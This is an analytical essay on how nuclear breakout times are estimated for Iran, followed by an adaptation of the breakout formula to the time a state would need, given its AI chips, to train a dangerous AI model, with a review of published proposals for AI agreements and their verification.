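American breakout estimates under the 2015 deal left out secret plants, which Washington thought Iran was more likely to use than its declared ones. In late 2024, Albright saw a growing risk that Iran would build a secret plant with 500 to 1,000 advanced centrifuges. Iran was then installing thousands of them at its declared sites, and the IAEA had not monitored Iran's centrifuge workshops for more than three years.

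Iran Watch estimates that a plant of about 1,000 centrifuges would need nine days to make one bomb's worth from 60 percent uranium, but about ten months from natural uranium. This difference is the best reply to the objection about covert plants. Without uranium from its declared stock, a country would need many months of secret enrichment, and it would also have to mine the uranium and convert it to gas unnoticed. If it took uranium from the declared stock, inspectors could notice the loss. Safeguards on declared uranium therefore limit the covert route too, as long as inspectors have access, which they have not had in Iran since June 2025.

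The Congressional Research Service says that neither the U.S. government nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence of covert production in Iran. This is only mildly reassuring, because 21 of the countries in Fuhrmann and Tkach's data built at least one plant in secret.

Albright points out that a government might not need a secret plant. It could refuse inspectors entry to a declared one, enrich the uranium to 90 percent, and remove it before they returned.

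### Detection and response

A breakout time is useful to other governments only if they can notice the breakout and act before it ends. The time left for a response is:

time left = breakout time − time until detection − time to confirm

Suppose inspectors visit on a fixed schedule and a state starts its breakout just after they leave. At the next visit they find the cascades rearranged and need five days to confirm and report it. The last column adds three weeks in which the state refuses them entry.

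| Breakout time | Visits every 30 days | Visits every 7 days | Visits every 7 days, entry refused for 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 330 days left | 353 days left | 332 days left |
| 3 months | 55 days left | 78 days left | 57 days left |
| 3 weeks | None | 9 days left | None |
| 1 week | None | None | None |

Weekly visits add only 23 days to an already long response time if breakout takes a year, but they give nine days of warning instead of none if it takes three weeks. If governments need a month to agree on what to do, they have enough time only in the cases in the top two rows.

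Surprise visits help, because the state can't time its breakout to avoid them. If visits come at random, one every *I* days on average, the chance that none falls within a breakout of *T* days is:

P(no visit) = e^(−T/I)

If inspectors visit at random times, the chance that they miss a one-week breakout is 79 percent when visits average one a month and 37 percent when they average one a week. For a three-month breakout with monthly visits on average, the chance is 5 percent. Even if inspectors detect the breakout, it may be too late to stop it.

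Albright suggests that Iran could delay detection by a few weeks by claiming a fire, an accident or a security incident at a site such as Fordow. Refusing inspectors entry is a warning, but an ambiguous one. In April 2024, after Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, it closed its nuclear sites to inspectors for a day, probably because it feared an attack on the sites. Brewer notes that other governments could have read this as an attempt to break out. If breakout took a week, waiting a day to find out would use up a seventh of that time.

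Defenders reply that inspectors don't have to depend on visits. Under the 2015 deal the IAEA also had electronic seals and online enrichment monitors, which could have shortened detection time to days or less. Iran cut off that data in 2021. IAEA and American officials have said they were confident they would detect a breakout at declared or secret sites. But they could still detect one too late, and outsiders would find it hard to test their confidence.

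Including the remaining weapon work lengthens the estimate, but governments would find the extra time harder to use. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium is easy to move, so bombing an enrichment plant achieves little once the material has left it. There would also be little extra time if Iran delayed enrichment until the weapon work was nearly complete, as Albright suggests it could.

### Organization

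The breakout formula doesn't account for bad management. Sagan summarizes Jacques Hymans's argument that "neopatrimonial" regimes take longer to master nuclear technology and fail more often. In these regimes, one ruler governs personally, buys loyalty with state resources and faces no checks. In Romania, the dictator's wife, Elena Ceaușescu, ran the nuclear program and hired scientists mainly for their willingness to promote her for a Nobel Prize in chemistry. An American commission called Libya "an inept bungler". Political rivalry can also hold a program back. In the 1960s, Gamal Abdel Nasser gave Egypt's weapons program little money or priority, partly because its head was an ally of his main rival.

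North Korea is the hard case for this argument because Hymans counts it among these regimes, yet it produced plutonium despite sanctions and tested a device in 2006. The yield was somewhere between 0.2 and 1 kiloton, and Hymans (2010), in *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?*, calls the test by far the weakest first test in history. Sagan replies that observers widely considered the next test, in 2009, a success. By September 2017 North Korea had carried out four more, the last far more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb.

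Sagan also cites Saddam Hussein's Iraq, where corruption was widespread and laboratory officials exaggerated their progress out of fear. But after the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's program turned out to have been much closer to a weapon than the CIA had estimated. These cases fit a prediction of delay better than one of failure. North Korea's program was slow, with its first test coming about 20 years after the Yongbyon reactor started up, but it did produce a weapon.

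Breakout estimates already include some of the effect of organization on enrichment. Analysts work out the output of Iran's centrifuges from what its plants have produced, so any incompetence among the operators lowers the figure. No such record exists for weaponization in a country that has never built a bomb. An analyst who ignores organization will therefore make a larger error in the time to a finished weapon than in the breakout time.

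### The decision to build

A breakout estimate counts from a government's decision to build a weapon, and nobody outside the government may know whether it has made that decision. RUSI's *US and Israel said Iran’s nuclear weapons research was a reason* (2026), a radio interview with an analyst from a London defense institute, describes the political decision as the most critical step. The political scientist Vipin Narang calls states "hard hedgers" if they have many pieces of a weapons program in place but have not made that decision. Brewer puts Iran from 2023 to 2025 in this group.

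Iranian officials disagreed about what would trigger a decision to build a bomb. One cited an attack on Iranian soil, another a threat to the state's existence, and the general who guarded the nuclear sites cited even threats against those sites. By early 2025 Israel had done most of these things, and Iran had still not decided to build a bomb. In January 2025, American intelligence agencies judged that pressure was growing on the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, to restart the weapons program he had halted in 2003.

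The decision to build a weapon can even come after breakout. In a path that Albright calls gradual, Iran would make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium openly, while inspectors watched, and decide later whether to build a weapon. Breakout time would then be zero, and nobody could say when a bomb would be ready.

The usual reply is that intentions can change faster than enrichment capacity. In his 2004 speech, ElBaradei said that governments' intentions rest on their sense of security and "could therefore be subject to rapid change". Planning around capability is the cautious choice, especially when assessing a state that has hidden nuclear work before.

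Nuclear capability does not show that a threat is imminent. The Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) found no evidence for the Trump administration's claim of an imminent threat, though the president's envoy had just said that Iran was a week from having bomb material. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said in March 2026 that in June 2025 the agency had no information about a "structured systematic" Iranian program to build a weapon.

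Capability and intention also affect each other. Sagan observes that a government that badly wants a bomb will spend more and work faster, and that in a country already close to having one, supporters of a bomb can argue that building it would be easy. Albright and colleagues worried in April 2025 that Iran's weapon scientists could persuade its leaders to build a bomb just by promising a device within months. If they were right, a shorter time to a weapon made Iran more likely to decide to build one.

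Civilian nuclear agencies may push for or against a weapons program. Sagan suggests that a successful nuclear power industry has reason to oppose a weapons program because it depends on foreign finance and suppliers, while a struggling industry may want weapons work to justify its budget. He cites Itty Abraham's account of India, where disappointing results in nuclear power encouraged the laboratories to lobby for a bomb.

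### One device or an arsenal

Breakout calculations cover only the material for one bomb. A government that wants to test a bomb and still have one to use needs at least two.

How much this matters depends on the size of the enriched uranium stock. Under the 2015 deal, a first bomb would have used up all of Iran's low-enriched uranium. Making a second from natural uranium would have taken the same centrifuges about 16 more months at 4,050 SWU a year. With Iran's June 2025 stock, enough material for a second bomb would have followed the first within days. The time to a first bomb alone therefore gives a fuller picture of a large program than of a small one.

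An arsenal also requires more than material. India tested several devices in May 1998, but Hymans cites an estimate that it needed at least another year before it had weapons it could ready in an emergency. Albright thinks Iran would have to deliver a crude device by truck, ship or perhaps a large aircraft.

A government that wants to prevent any new nuclear state can reasonably focus on a country's first bomb. Whether having the material for that bomb already makes the country a nuclear weapon state is a separate question.

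### When a state becomes a nuclear weapon state

Hymans argues that officials and analysts have changed their definition of a nuclear state without ever deciding to. They used to count a state as nuclear from its first nuclear test. The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a device before 1967. Since the early 1990s, officials and analysts have more often counted a state as nuclear once it has one significant quantity of fissile material.

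In 1993 an American intelligence estimate judged it more likely than not that North Korea had one or two nuclear weapons, though it had tested none. By 2002 the CIA was telling Congress without qualification that North Korea had them. When a reporter asked ElBaradei in 2004 whether North Korea had made weapons or only the material for them, he answered, "What's the difference?"

The argument for using the significant quantity comes from Albert Wohlstetter and two coauthors, who wrote in 1979 that if a government could use a nuclear weapon within days or hours, then in practice it had one. Safeguards are supposed to give other countries time to react, and they can't do that if the last steps go that quickly. Albright and colleagues also say that building the weapon is usually less difficult than acquiring the means to make plutonium or weapons-grade uranium. Inspectors can also weigh uranium,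 which is easier than finding weapon designs stored on a laptop. Henry Sokolski, a nonproliferation advocate, edited a book that goes further, arguing that the NPT should bar states without nuclear weapons from acquiring a significant quantity, or even the plants that could quickly make one.

One of Hymans's objections to the significant-quantity line is that outsiders often can't tell whether a state has crossed it, which leaves room for guesswork and political pressure. In 2008 North Korea handed over about 18,000 pages of records, which reportedly showed that it had removed no plutonium from its reactor before 1992. If so, American officials had been wrong for 15 years. Sagan, writing in the same year as Hymans, states that the IAEA found North Korea had taken plutonium-bearing fuel from the reactor between 1989 and 1991. The two specialists disagreed about a basic fact the line depends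 on, which supports Hymans's objection whichever of them is right.

Hymans also thinks that officials underestimate the work needed to turn fissile material into a weapon. One American official described that work as "basic chemistry, basic machinery, and a truck", but North Korea's first test then largely failed. Finally, a lower threshold for counting as a nuclear state could change how states behave. Its supporters hope that governments will avoid making fissile material if doing so counts as going nuclear. Hymans answers that weak states might try to gain nuclear status with little effort, and that Japan might accept a status it never chose. He offers no evidence that either would happen, and the supporters have none for their prediction.

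The table compares the two lines for four countries.

| Country | If the line is a test | If the line is a significant quantity | What the country had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Not a weapon state | A weapon state | An untested arsenal, probably since 1973 or earlier |
| Japan | Not a weapon state | A weapon state | Tonnes of plutonium and no weapons program |
| North Korea, 2002 | Not a weapon state | A weapon state, on American estimates | No test for four more years |
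| South Africa, 1980s | Depends on a suspected test in 1979 | A weapon state | Six weapons |

Defining a nuclear-armed state as one that has tested a weapon misclassifies Israel and perhaps South Africa, and defining it as one that has enough fissile material for a weapon misclassifies Japan. Hymans considers Israel a unique case, and he notes that American intelligence learned that Israel and Pakistan had weapons soon after each acquired them, though neither had tested one by then.

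He would still use a nuclear test as the threshold but flag states that have a significant quantity and a weapons program under military control. He reasons that officers value surprise more than civilian leaders do and are more willing to skip a test. Of the ten states that built nuclear weapons, the four with programs outside military control all tested first, while two or three of the six with military-run programs did not. This is weak evidence, because if three of the ten had skipped testing at random, there would be about a one in six chance that all three had military-run programs.

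Both sides are partly right because they want the line for different purposes. A test is better evidence that a country has a working bomb, but it comes too late for anyone who wants to prevent one. Fissile material gives warning early enough to act on, but many countries that have it will never build a weapon. Breakout estimates depend only on the assumption that a significant quantity is a sensible point at which to raise an alarm. Hymans accepts that tracking fissile material is worthwhile. He objects when officials treat a country that could soon have a bomb as if it already had one.

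### Adding points for intent

The Institute for Science and International Security tries to cover some of the missing factors with its Iran Threat Geiger Counter, which assigns up to 30 points in each of six categories, for a maximum of 180. Staff assign the points by judgment and explain their reasons. The 2024 column below was calculated by working back from the changes they report.

| Category | February 2024 | April 2025 |
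|---|---|---|
| Hostile actions | 28 | 20 |
| Hostile rhetoric | 29 | 29 |
| Lack of transparency | 21 | 24 |
| Nuclear breakout | 30 | 30 |
| Sensitive nuclear capabilities | 22 | 27 |
| Beyond breakout (weaponization) | 21 | 27 |
| **Total** | **151** | **157** |

The extra categories include information that a breakout time leaves out. The breakout score had been at its maximum since 2022, so it could not rise when Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium roughly doubled in a year. The weaponization score rose by six points because of the computer modeling, renewed work at old explosives sites, and reports that a secret team was exploring a faster, cruder design. Brewer says this kind of work became a key factor in Israel's decision to attack two months later.

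The total is harder to defend because Israel's victories lowered it while making an Iranian decision to build a bomb more likely. Albright and colleagues cut the hostile actions score by eight points because Israel had crippled Hezbollah and Hamas and exposed the weakness of Iran's missiles and air defenses. But those defeats also gave Iran a stronger reason to want a bomb, and Albright and colleagues themselves describe the setbacks as an important backdrop as Iran's leaders consider one.

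The result also depends on the choice to weight all six categories equally. The four categories about transparency and capability rose from 94 points to 108, while the two about hostility fell from 57 to 49. If the hostility categories counted double, the total would have gone from 208 to 206 out of 240, and the institute would have reported a slight improvement instead of a growing danger. Nothing in the method shows which weighting is right. The label also depends on small differences, since the 2024 score of 151 was the lowest that counts as "Extreme Danger".

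Albright and colleagues say that a threat comes from a combination of hostile intentions and capabilities, which suggests multiplying the scores rather than adding them. With addition, a very hostile country with no nuclear program could collect 60 points for its actions and rhetoric alone. Some evidence also counts more than once, such as the new centrifuges at Fordow, which appear in the discussions of breakout, sensitive capabilities and weaponization.

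The ν-CLEAR model estimates its weights from data on many countries instead of choosing them arbitrarily. The institute's weights could not be estimated this way, because no dataset of past cases includes both a country's hostility and how soon it built a bomb. The category scores are more useful than their sum, and a reader who disagrees with the institute's weights can apply others.

### Sagan's chimera

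Sagan concludes that any general measure of nuclear latency "is likely to be a chimera". He contrasts it with pregnancy, which lasts about nine months for nearly all women. Countries that start from the same technical point are likely to take different lengths of time to get a bomb, so no single number can apply to all of them.

He still thinks that researchers can learn more about how long particular steps take. For example, he proposes studying the time between a country's first weapons-usable material and its first test or suspected arsenal, which could give weaponization estimates a firmer basis than engineers' guesses. The dates are often uncertain, though, and an average of these periods would need the same caution as the Pacific Northwest laboratory's averages for enrichment. He also wants research on why some regimes manage their programs better than others, and on whether tighter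 export controls have slowed newcomers.

His criticism applies less to breakout estimates for a single program than to the indices, because the estimates' claim is narrower. The separative work needed for 25 kg of uranium-235 is the same in any country with the same feed and tails, and inspectors with access can check the stock and the machines. Problems arise when the results are compared between countries. The Dutch plant at Almelo could, by the formula, do the work for one bomb from natural uranium in about nine hours, far less time than any official estimate for Iran. Its operators would first have to rearrange the cascades, but even with months added for that, the figure would be a very poor measure of how close the Netherlands is to a nuclear weapon.

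## Calculating a time to dangerous capability from a state's AI compute

An analyst could divide work by capacity in the same way to ask how soon a state could produce a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) system. Developers make a large AI model by training it, which means running an enormous number of calculations on specialized chips. They count the calculations in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as single additions and multiplications) and call the total for one model its training compute. Some developers and governments also set dangerous-capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in areas such as cyberattack or biology that they treat as hazardous. If an analyst knew how much training compute it took to reach such a threshold, the closest counterpart of breakout time would be:

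time = training compute required / (chips × speed × utilization × share redirected)

Speed is the number of operations per second a chip can perform, as stated by its maker. Utilization is the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. The last term is the share of a country's chips that its government could move from other work to this run.

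### Matching each term to its nuclear counterpart

In an estimate of the time to dangerous capability, AI chips are more like centrifuges than fissile material, because they can be reused after a training run, whereas a bomb uses up its uranium. Supporters of AI agreements often compare chips to fissile material, which makes sense for export controls. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, bases that comparison on the idea that tracking one scarce resource covers most of the risk.

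| Term | Nuclear counterpart | How well outsiders can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute required | Separative work needed | Poorly: analysts estimate it only after a model exists, and it falls as methods improve |
| Chips | Centrifuges | Fairly well in the United States, less well in China |
| Speed of one chip | Output of one centrifuge | Well, because makers publish it |
| Utilization | Losses from broken centrifuges and badly arranged cascades | Poorly, without the operator's logs |
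| Share redirected | None | Hardly at all before a crisis |

Two of these matches are weak. The separative work needed is fixed once the feed and tails are chosen, but the compute needed to train a given ability depends on the training method, and developers keep finding methods that need less.

The share redirected is the other weak match. Iran's government runs its own enrichment plants, so a breakout estimate for Iran doesn't need this term. But companies own most AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that companies held about 80 percent of the computing power in its data in 2025, and governments and universities about 15 percent. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models, five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A government could rent these chips or seize them in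 an emergency, but nobody can measure in advance how many it would get.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how five leading developers divide their chips among research, training and inference, which means running finished models for customers. These estimates could help show how many chips a company could move into training, but not how many a government could order it to move.

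Chip speed is easier to observe than centrifuge output, which analysts have to infer from Iran's production. But a chip's rated speed can overstate its performance in practice. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. A state that relied on these chips would probably have lower utilization, meaning it would get a smaller fraction of their rated speed.

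### A worked example

Suppose the end point is to repeat a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest for which Epoch AI had published an estimate by September 2025. This choice is arbitrary, since nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at that amount of training compute. Suppose also that the state has 100,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 FLOP per second. That is about the speed of Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a standard unit, at the 16-bit precision common in training.

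1. Together the chips are rated at 100,000 × 10^15, or 10^20 FLOP per second.
2. At 40 percent utilization, they perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second.
3. The run takes 5 × 10^26 / (4 × 10^19) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

At 40 percent utilization, it takes 145 days with 100,000 chips and about 36 days with 400,000. Both figures assume that the state can use all of its chips. If it could redirect only a quarter of the 400,000, it would need 145 days. If utilization were 25 percent, 100,000 chips would take 231 days.

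Neither cluster is exceptional by the standards of late 2026. Epoch AI lists xAI's Colossus 1 as the largest AI data center in September 2024, with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, and reports that the size of the largest has doubled every seven months since. A site of 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly the size of the largest in November 2026, could do the run in about 12 days.

The formula also assumes a fixed number of chips, which matters for states that have few. A state with 20,000 chips would need almost two years. But the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*. If the state's stock grew that fast and it could add new chips during the run, it would finish in about a year. Pilz and colleagues also cite work suggesting that very long runs are inefficient, and a 16-month run would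 already be longer than optimal. A state facing a two-year run might do better to wait for more chips before starting, so its time to a dangerous capability depends on its future purchases as well as its present stock.

### How algorithmic progress shortens the time

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time after *t* years is:

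time after *t* years = time today / r^t

The table applies this to the worked example, with the same chips throughout.

| Years from now | 100,000 chips, 3× a year | 100,000 chips, 6× a year | 400,000 chips, 3× a year | 400,000 chips, 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 days | 145 days | 36 days | 36 days |
| 1 | 48 days | 24 days | 12 days | 6 days |
| 2 | 16 days | 4 days | 4 days | 1 day |
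| 3 | 5 days | 16 hours | 32 hours | 4 hours |

Even at the slower rate, the time for the state with 100,000 chips falls from almost five months to five days in three years. The state doesn't have to buy anything, so an inspector counting its chips would see no change. Iran's breakout time also fell from a year to a week in a few years, but Iran had to install centrifuges and enrich uranium while inspectors watched.

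A state could instead keep the run at 145 days and use fewer chips. If the compute needed falls 3× a year, the run would take about 33,000 chips after one year and 3,700 after three. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips in March 2025, so 100,000 similar chips would need about 150 megawatts and 3,700 would need under 6. A 150-megawatt site would draw as much power as 125,000 households, which is hard to hide, while 3,700 chips could fit into an ordinary data center.

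The rate of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain number in the calculation. The usual figure of about 3× a year comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which used data from 2012 to 2023 and mainly covered pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher rates. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI and favors international limits on it.

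MIRI's analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several levels on an index of AI ability, it identifies the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line through those models gives the rate of progress at that level. The median slope is 16× a year, and an average with weights chosen by judgment is about 60×. Taking other studies into account, the analysis predicts about 20× for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×.

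In the example with 100,000 chips, a factor of 20 would cut the time from 145 days to about a week in one year. The time would be 72 days at one end of MIRI's interval and 17 hours at the other. Changing one of the usual inputs to an estimate of breakout time from natural uranium changes the result by less than half, so no single nuclear input is nearly as uncertain.

MIRI's rate is for catching up to a level that someone else has already reached. This suits a state that wants to repeat an earlier run, but the rate may be too high for three reasons. Developers may have tuned newer models to the tests that make up the index. Many newer models also reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computing from training to use, so the state would need more chips to run the model. Some of the savings may come from distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a stronger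 one, and a state could do this only if it had access to the stronger model.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more, but calls existing estimates "incredibly uncertain". Relaxing some of their statistical assumptions could change them by close to a factor of ten. Much of the improvement may also come from better training data rather than better algorithms, in which case a state would need the data as well as the published methods.

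It is also unclear how much a state with few chips could contribute to this progress itself. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a review in which University of Chicago researchers found that the largest advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and test. Such a state would probably have to rely on what others publish or leak.

This calculation assumes a fixed level of ability. If the goal were instead to match the newest models, the requirement would rise, because the compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, as Pilz and colleagues report. On that trend, it would go from 5 × 10^26 FLOP to at least 2 × 10^27 in a year, and 100,000 chips would need at least 19 months to supply it. A state could therefore get closer to a fixed level of ability while falling further behind the newest models.

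### What data a measurer would have

Estimates of a state's AI compute have to rely on public data because no agency inspects AI chips the way the IAEA inspects centrifuges. Pilz and colleagues collected information on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, mostly from company announcements, a public ranking of supercomputers and Epoch AI's list of notable models. In March 2025, about 75 percent of the computing power in their data was in the United States and 15 percent in China.

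| Location | Capacity in H100-equivalents | Capacity at 16-bit precision, in FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 850,000 | 9.1 × 10^20 |
| China | 110,000 | 1.9 × 10^20 |
| European Union | 50,000 | 5.6 × 10^19 |

Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, so the true totals are probably 5 to 10 times larger. They think the national shares are more reliable than the totals because they could check the shares against other data.

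The choice of unit also matters. The first column compares each system with the H100 at the lowest precision its chips support, while the second measures all of them at 16-bit precision. China's total is equivalent to 110,000 of the worked example's chips by one measure and 190,000 by the other. The American lead is nearly eight to one in H100-equivalents but less than five to one at 16-bit precision. The figure in the paper's text, "almost 9 times", matches neither column. Analysts of Iran's program have a similar problem when they confuse kilograms of uranium with kilograms of uranium hexafluoride.

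Newer data cover individual sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks a site at New Carlisle, used by Amazon and the AI company Anthropic, first in November 2026 at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2, in Tennessee, at about 946. Epoch AI finds sites through announcements, permits and satellite images. It estimates their power from the number and type of chips if it knows them, and otherwise from the cooling equipment visible outside. About 80 percent of its estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI cautions that a data center can run many jobs at once, so its full capacity isn't necessarily available for one training run.

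A data center's power is a poor guide to its computing capacity unless one also knows which chips it uses. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia that runs on Chinese chips and has about 170 megawatts of power, 18 percent of Colossus 2's. Yet Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts its computing capacity at only 7 percent of Colossus 2's. Estimating the Chinese site's capacity from its power alone, using Colossus 2's ratio of computing capacity to power, would give a figure more than two and a half times too high.

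The example run would take about six months on all of Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI projects that the site will have 141,000 by early 2028, which would cut the time to about three and a half months.

An agreement could provide better data. A War on the Rocks article on lessons from nuclear test bans points out that data centers and their power supplies are visible, and that a treaty could require operators to hand over usage logs. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says a verification system could confirm the size and speed of computing resources. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that governments could verify rules on AI development in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, including installing special verification hardware. Such logs and hardware could make the chip count, speed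 and utilization about as well known as Iran's centrifuges were before 2021, but they would not show how much compute a new training method saves.

### Rough estimates for China, the European Union and Japan

China is the best-studied case outside the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 count, adds up four sources of chips:

| Source of chips | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
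|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad that Chinese users rent or control remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

Only the first three are inside China, and they total about 1.8 million. The rest are abroad. Chinese companies use them, but the host country or the owner could cut off access, so a state planning a secret or hostile project could not count on them. ChinaTalk also doubts that these chips suit large training runs, because of delays in the connection to China, though a reader's comment on the article disputes this. The delays should matter little if the whole run takes place in the foreign data center.

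Epoch AI's figures agree fairly well with ChinaTalk's total for China. Epoch AI estimates that about 10 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself. That share of the world total ChinaTalk cites, about 20 million, is 2 million. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling, 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), is higher than ChinaTalk's. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk takes many of its inputs from Epoch AI.

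Some published figures for China are too low by design. The Federal Reserve (2026) calls its Chinese data lower-bound estimates because they include only verified systems. The Chinese total in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out smuggled chips and counts chips by the owner's nationality, not by location.

The European Union's stock is harder to estimate. Multiplying Pilz and colleagues' 50,000 by 5 to 10 gives 250,000 to 500,000 in March 2025. If that stock then grew as fast as the world's, it would have reached about 0.8 to 1.7 million by spring 2026, or 4 to 8 percent of the world total. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe will have about 5 percent in 2031. But none of the EU's 27 governments could redirect the whole stock.

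For Japan, the standard example of nuclear latency, the estimate is little more than a guess. Pilz and colleagues describe Japan's role in AI supercomputing as marginal. If marginal means 0.5 to 2 percent of the world's stock of AI compute, Japan had 100,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, the same numbers as in the worked example.

The next table applies the formula to these stocks, with the same end point and 40 percent utilization. The American figure uses Epoch AI's estimate that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States.

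| Place | H100-equivalents, spring 2026 | Time with every chip | Time with a tenth of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 14 million | 1 day | 10 days |
| China (chips inside the country) | 1.8 million (1.1–3.0 million) | 8 days (5–13) | 80 days (50–125) |
| European Union | 0.8–1.7 million | 9–18 days | 3–6 months |
| Japan | 0.1–0.4 million | 36–145 days | 1–4 years |

The range for China is probably too wide, because it runs from the sum of the low ends of ChinaTalk's three ranges to the sum of their high ends. If the world's growth rate held, all of these stocks would have roughly doubled by November 2026, and the times would have halved.

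The times that assume a country uses every chip mean little, like the nine-hour breakout time for the Dutch enrichment plant at Almelo. A country's chips are in many buildings, belong to competing companies and differ in design, so nobody could run them all as one machine. The last column is closer to what a government could do, but the one-tenth share of chips it uses is an assumption. Using a fifth instead would halve each time in that column, which is a larger effect than most of the disagreement over how many chips China has.

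### Published proposals for an AI breakout time

Several writers have proposed something like a breakout time for AI, but the proposals described here do not calculate it from a state's chips. The compute formula therefore only illustrates how such a measure could work.

The most direct proposal is *AI Breakout Time*, a LessWrong essay from September 2026 modeled on the 2015 Iran deal. It defines breakout time as how long a skilled team with ample resources would need to get from the AI systems an agreement permits to gravely dangerous ones, meaning systems that can improve themselves without human help or help people carry out attacks with biological weapons. The essay's target is two to three years, because the author thinks estimates will be unreliable and wants the true time to be at least one year even if they are badly wrong.

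The essay treats limits on models and limits on chips as interchangeable ways to control breakout time. In its example, allowing GPT-6, OpenAI's newest flagship at the time, with a limit of N chips gives about the same breakout time as allowing an older Anthropic model, Fable 5.0, with a limit of 2N. Under the compute formula, a developer starting from GPT-6 therefore has about half as much work left as one starting from Fable 5.0. The example depends on this remaining work, but the essay doesn't say how to measure it.

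The paper also argues that AI differs from uranium because AI progress speeds up as models start to help with research, while having half the uranium for a bomb does not make the other half any faster to enrich. This is true when progress is measured in kilograms, but progress measured by enrichment level also speeds up toward the end, because most of the separative work comes at the start. For both AI and uranium, an agreement that sets its limit close to the end point leaves little time before a country reaches it.

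MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), uses limits on training compute instead of a target time. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. According to the draft's notes, the ban threshold is set low partly as a buffer against algorithmic progress.

The formula can show how long this buffer might last. The banned level is one five-hundredth of the run in the worked example. Algorithmic progress would make up that difference in about five and a half years at 3× a year, three and a half years at 6×, and two years at the 20× that MIRI expects. The draft would let the treaty's governing body adjust the thresholds as AI develops.

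The limit by itself gives no warning time where large clusters exist. In the worked example, 100,000 chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, so inspectors would have to watch the chips themselves. The draft also estimates that 16 H100s would take about a week to complete a run of 10^22 FLOP. That is correct at full rated speed, but at 40 percent utilization the run would take 18 days.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, comes closer to a time estimate when choosing how much notice a state should have to give before leaving an agreement. Finke considers a state outside the agreement that buys enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data center for them. The fastest such build so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt site would take 12 months. Finke recommends four months' notice so that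 members could respond before the outsider caught up. That is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of 86 treaties in an earlier study, but a month longer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's.

Four months is a cautious estimate because it covers only construction. As in a bomb project, the times for tasks that must be done in sequence add up. If the outsider had 100,000 chips and could begin training only when the building was ready, the run in the worked example would add almost five months, for a total of about nine.

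*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that rival states deter each other from racing to dominate AI by being ready to sabotage each other's projects, an arrangement it calls mutual assured AI malfunction. Like a strike on an enrichment plant, sabotage works only if a rival notices the project in time. In April 2025 MIRI published a post on changes the arrangement would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

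Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, does give a formula, for a somewhat different quantity. Suppose two countries agree to pause, and the one that is behind secretly continues. Gan asks how long it would take to reach the level at which the leader stopped. The follower advances through its own research at speed *a*. It also learns from the leader's published or leaked methods, which closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap *G* each month. If its own research speed stays constant, the catch-up time is:

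catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Gan takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. The follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. Under the simple formula, learning from the leader therefore initially provides about 80 percent of the follower's progress and closes about 13 percent of the gap each month. Catching up takes twice as long as the original lead because the follower has less left to learn as the gap closes.

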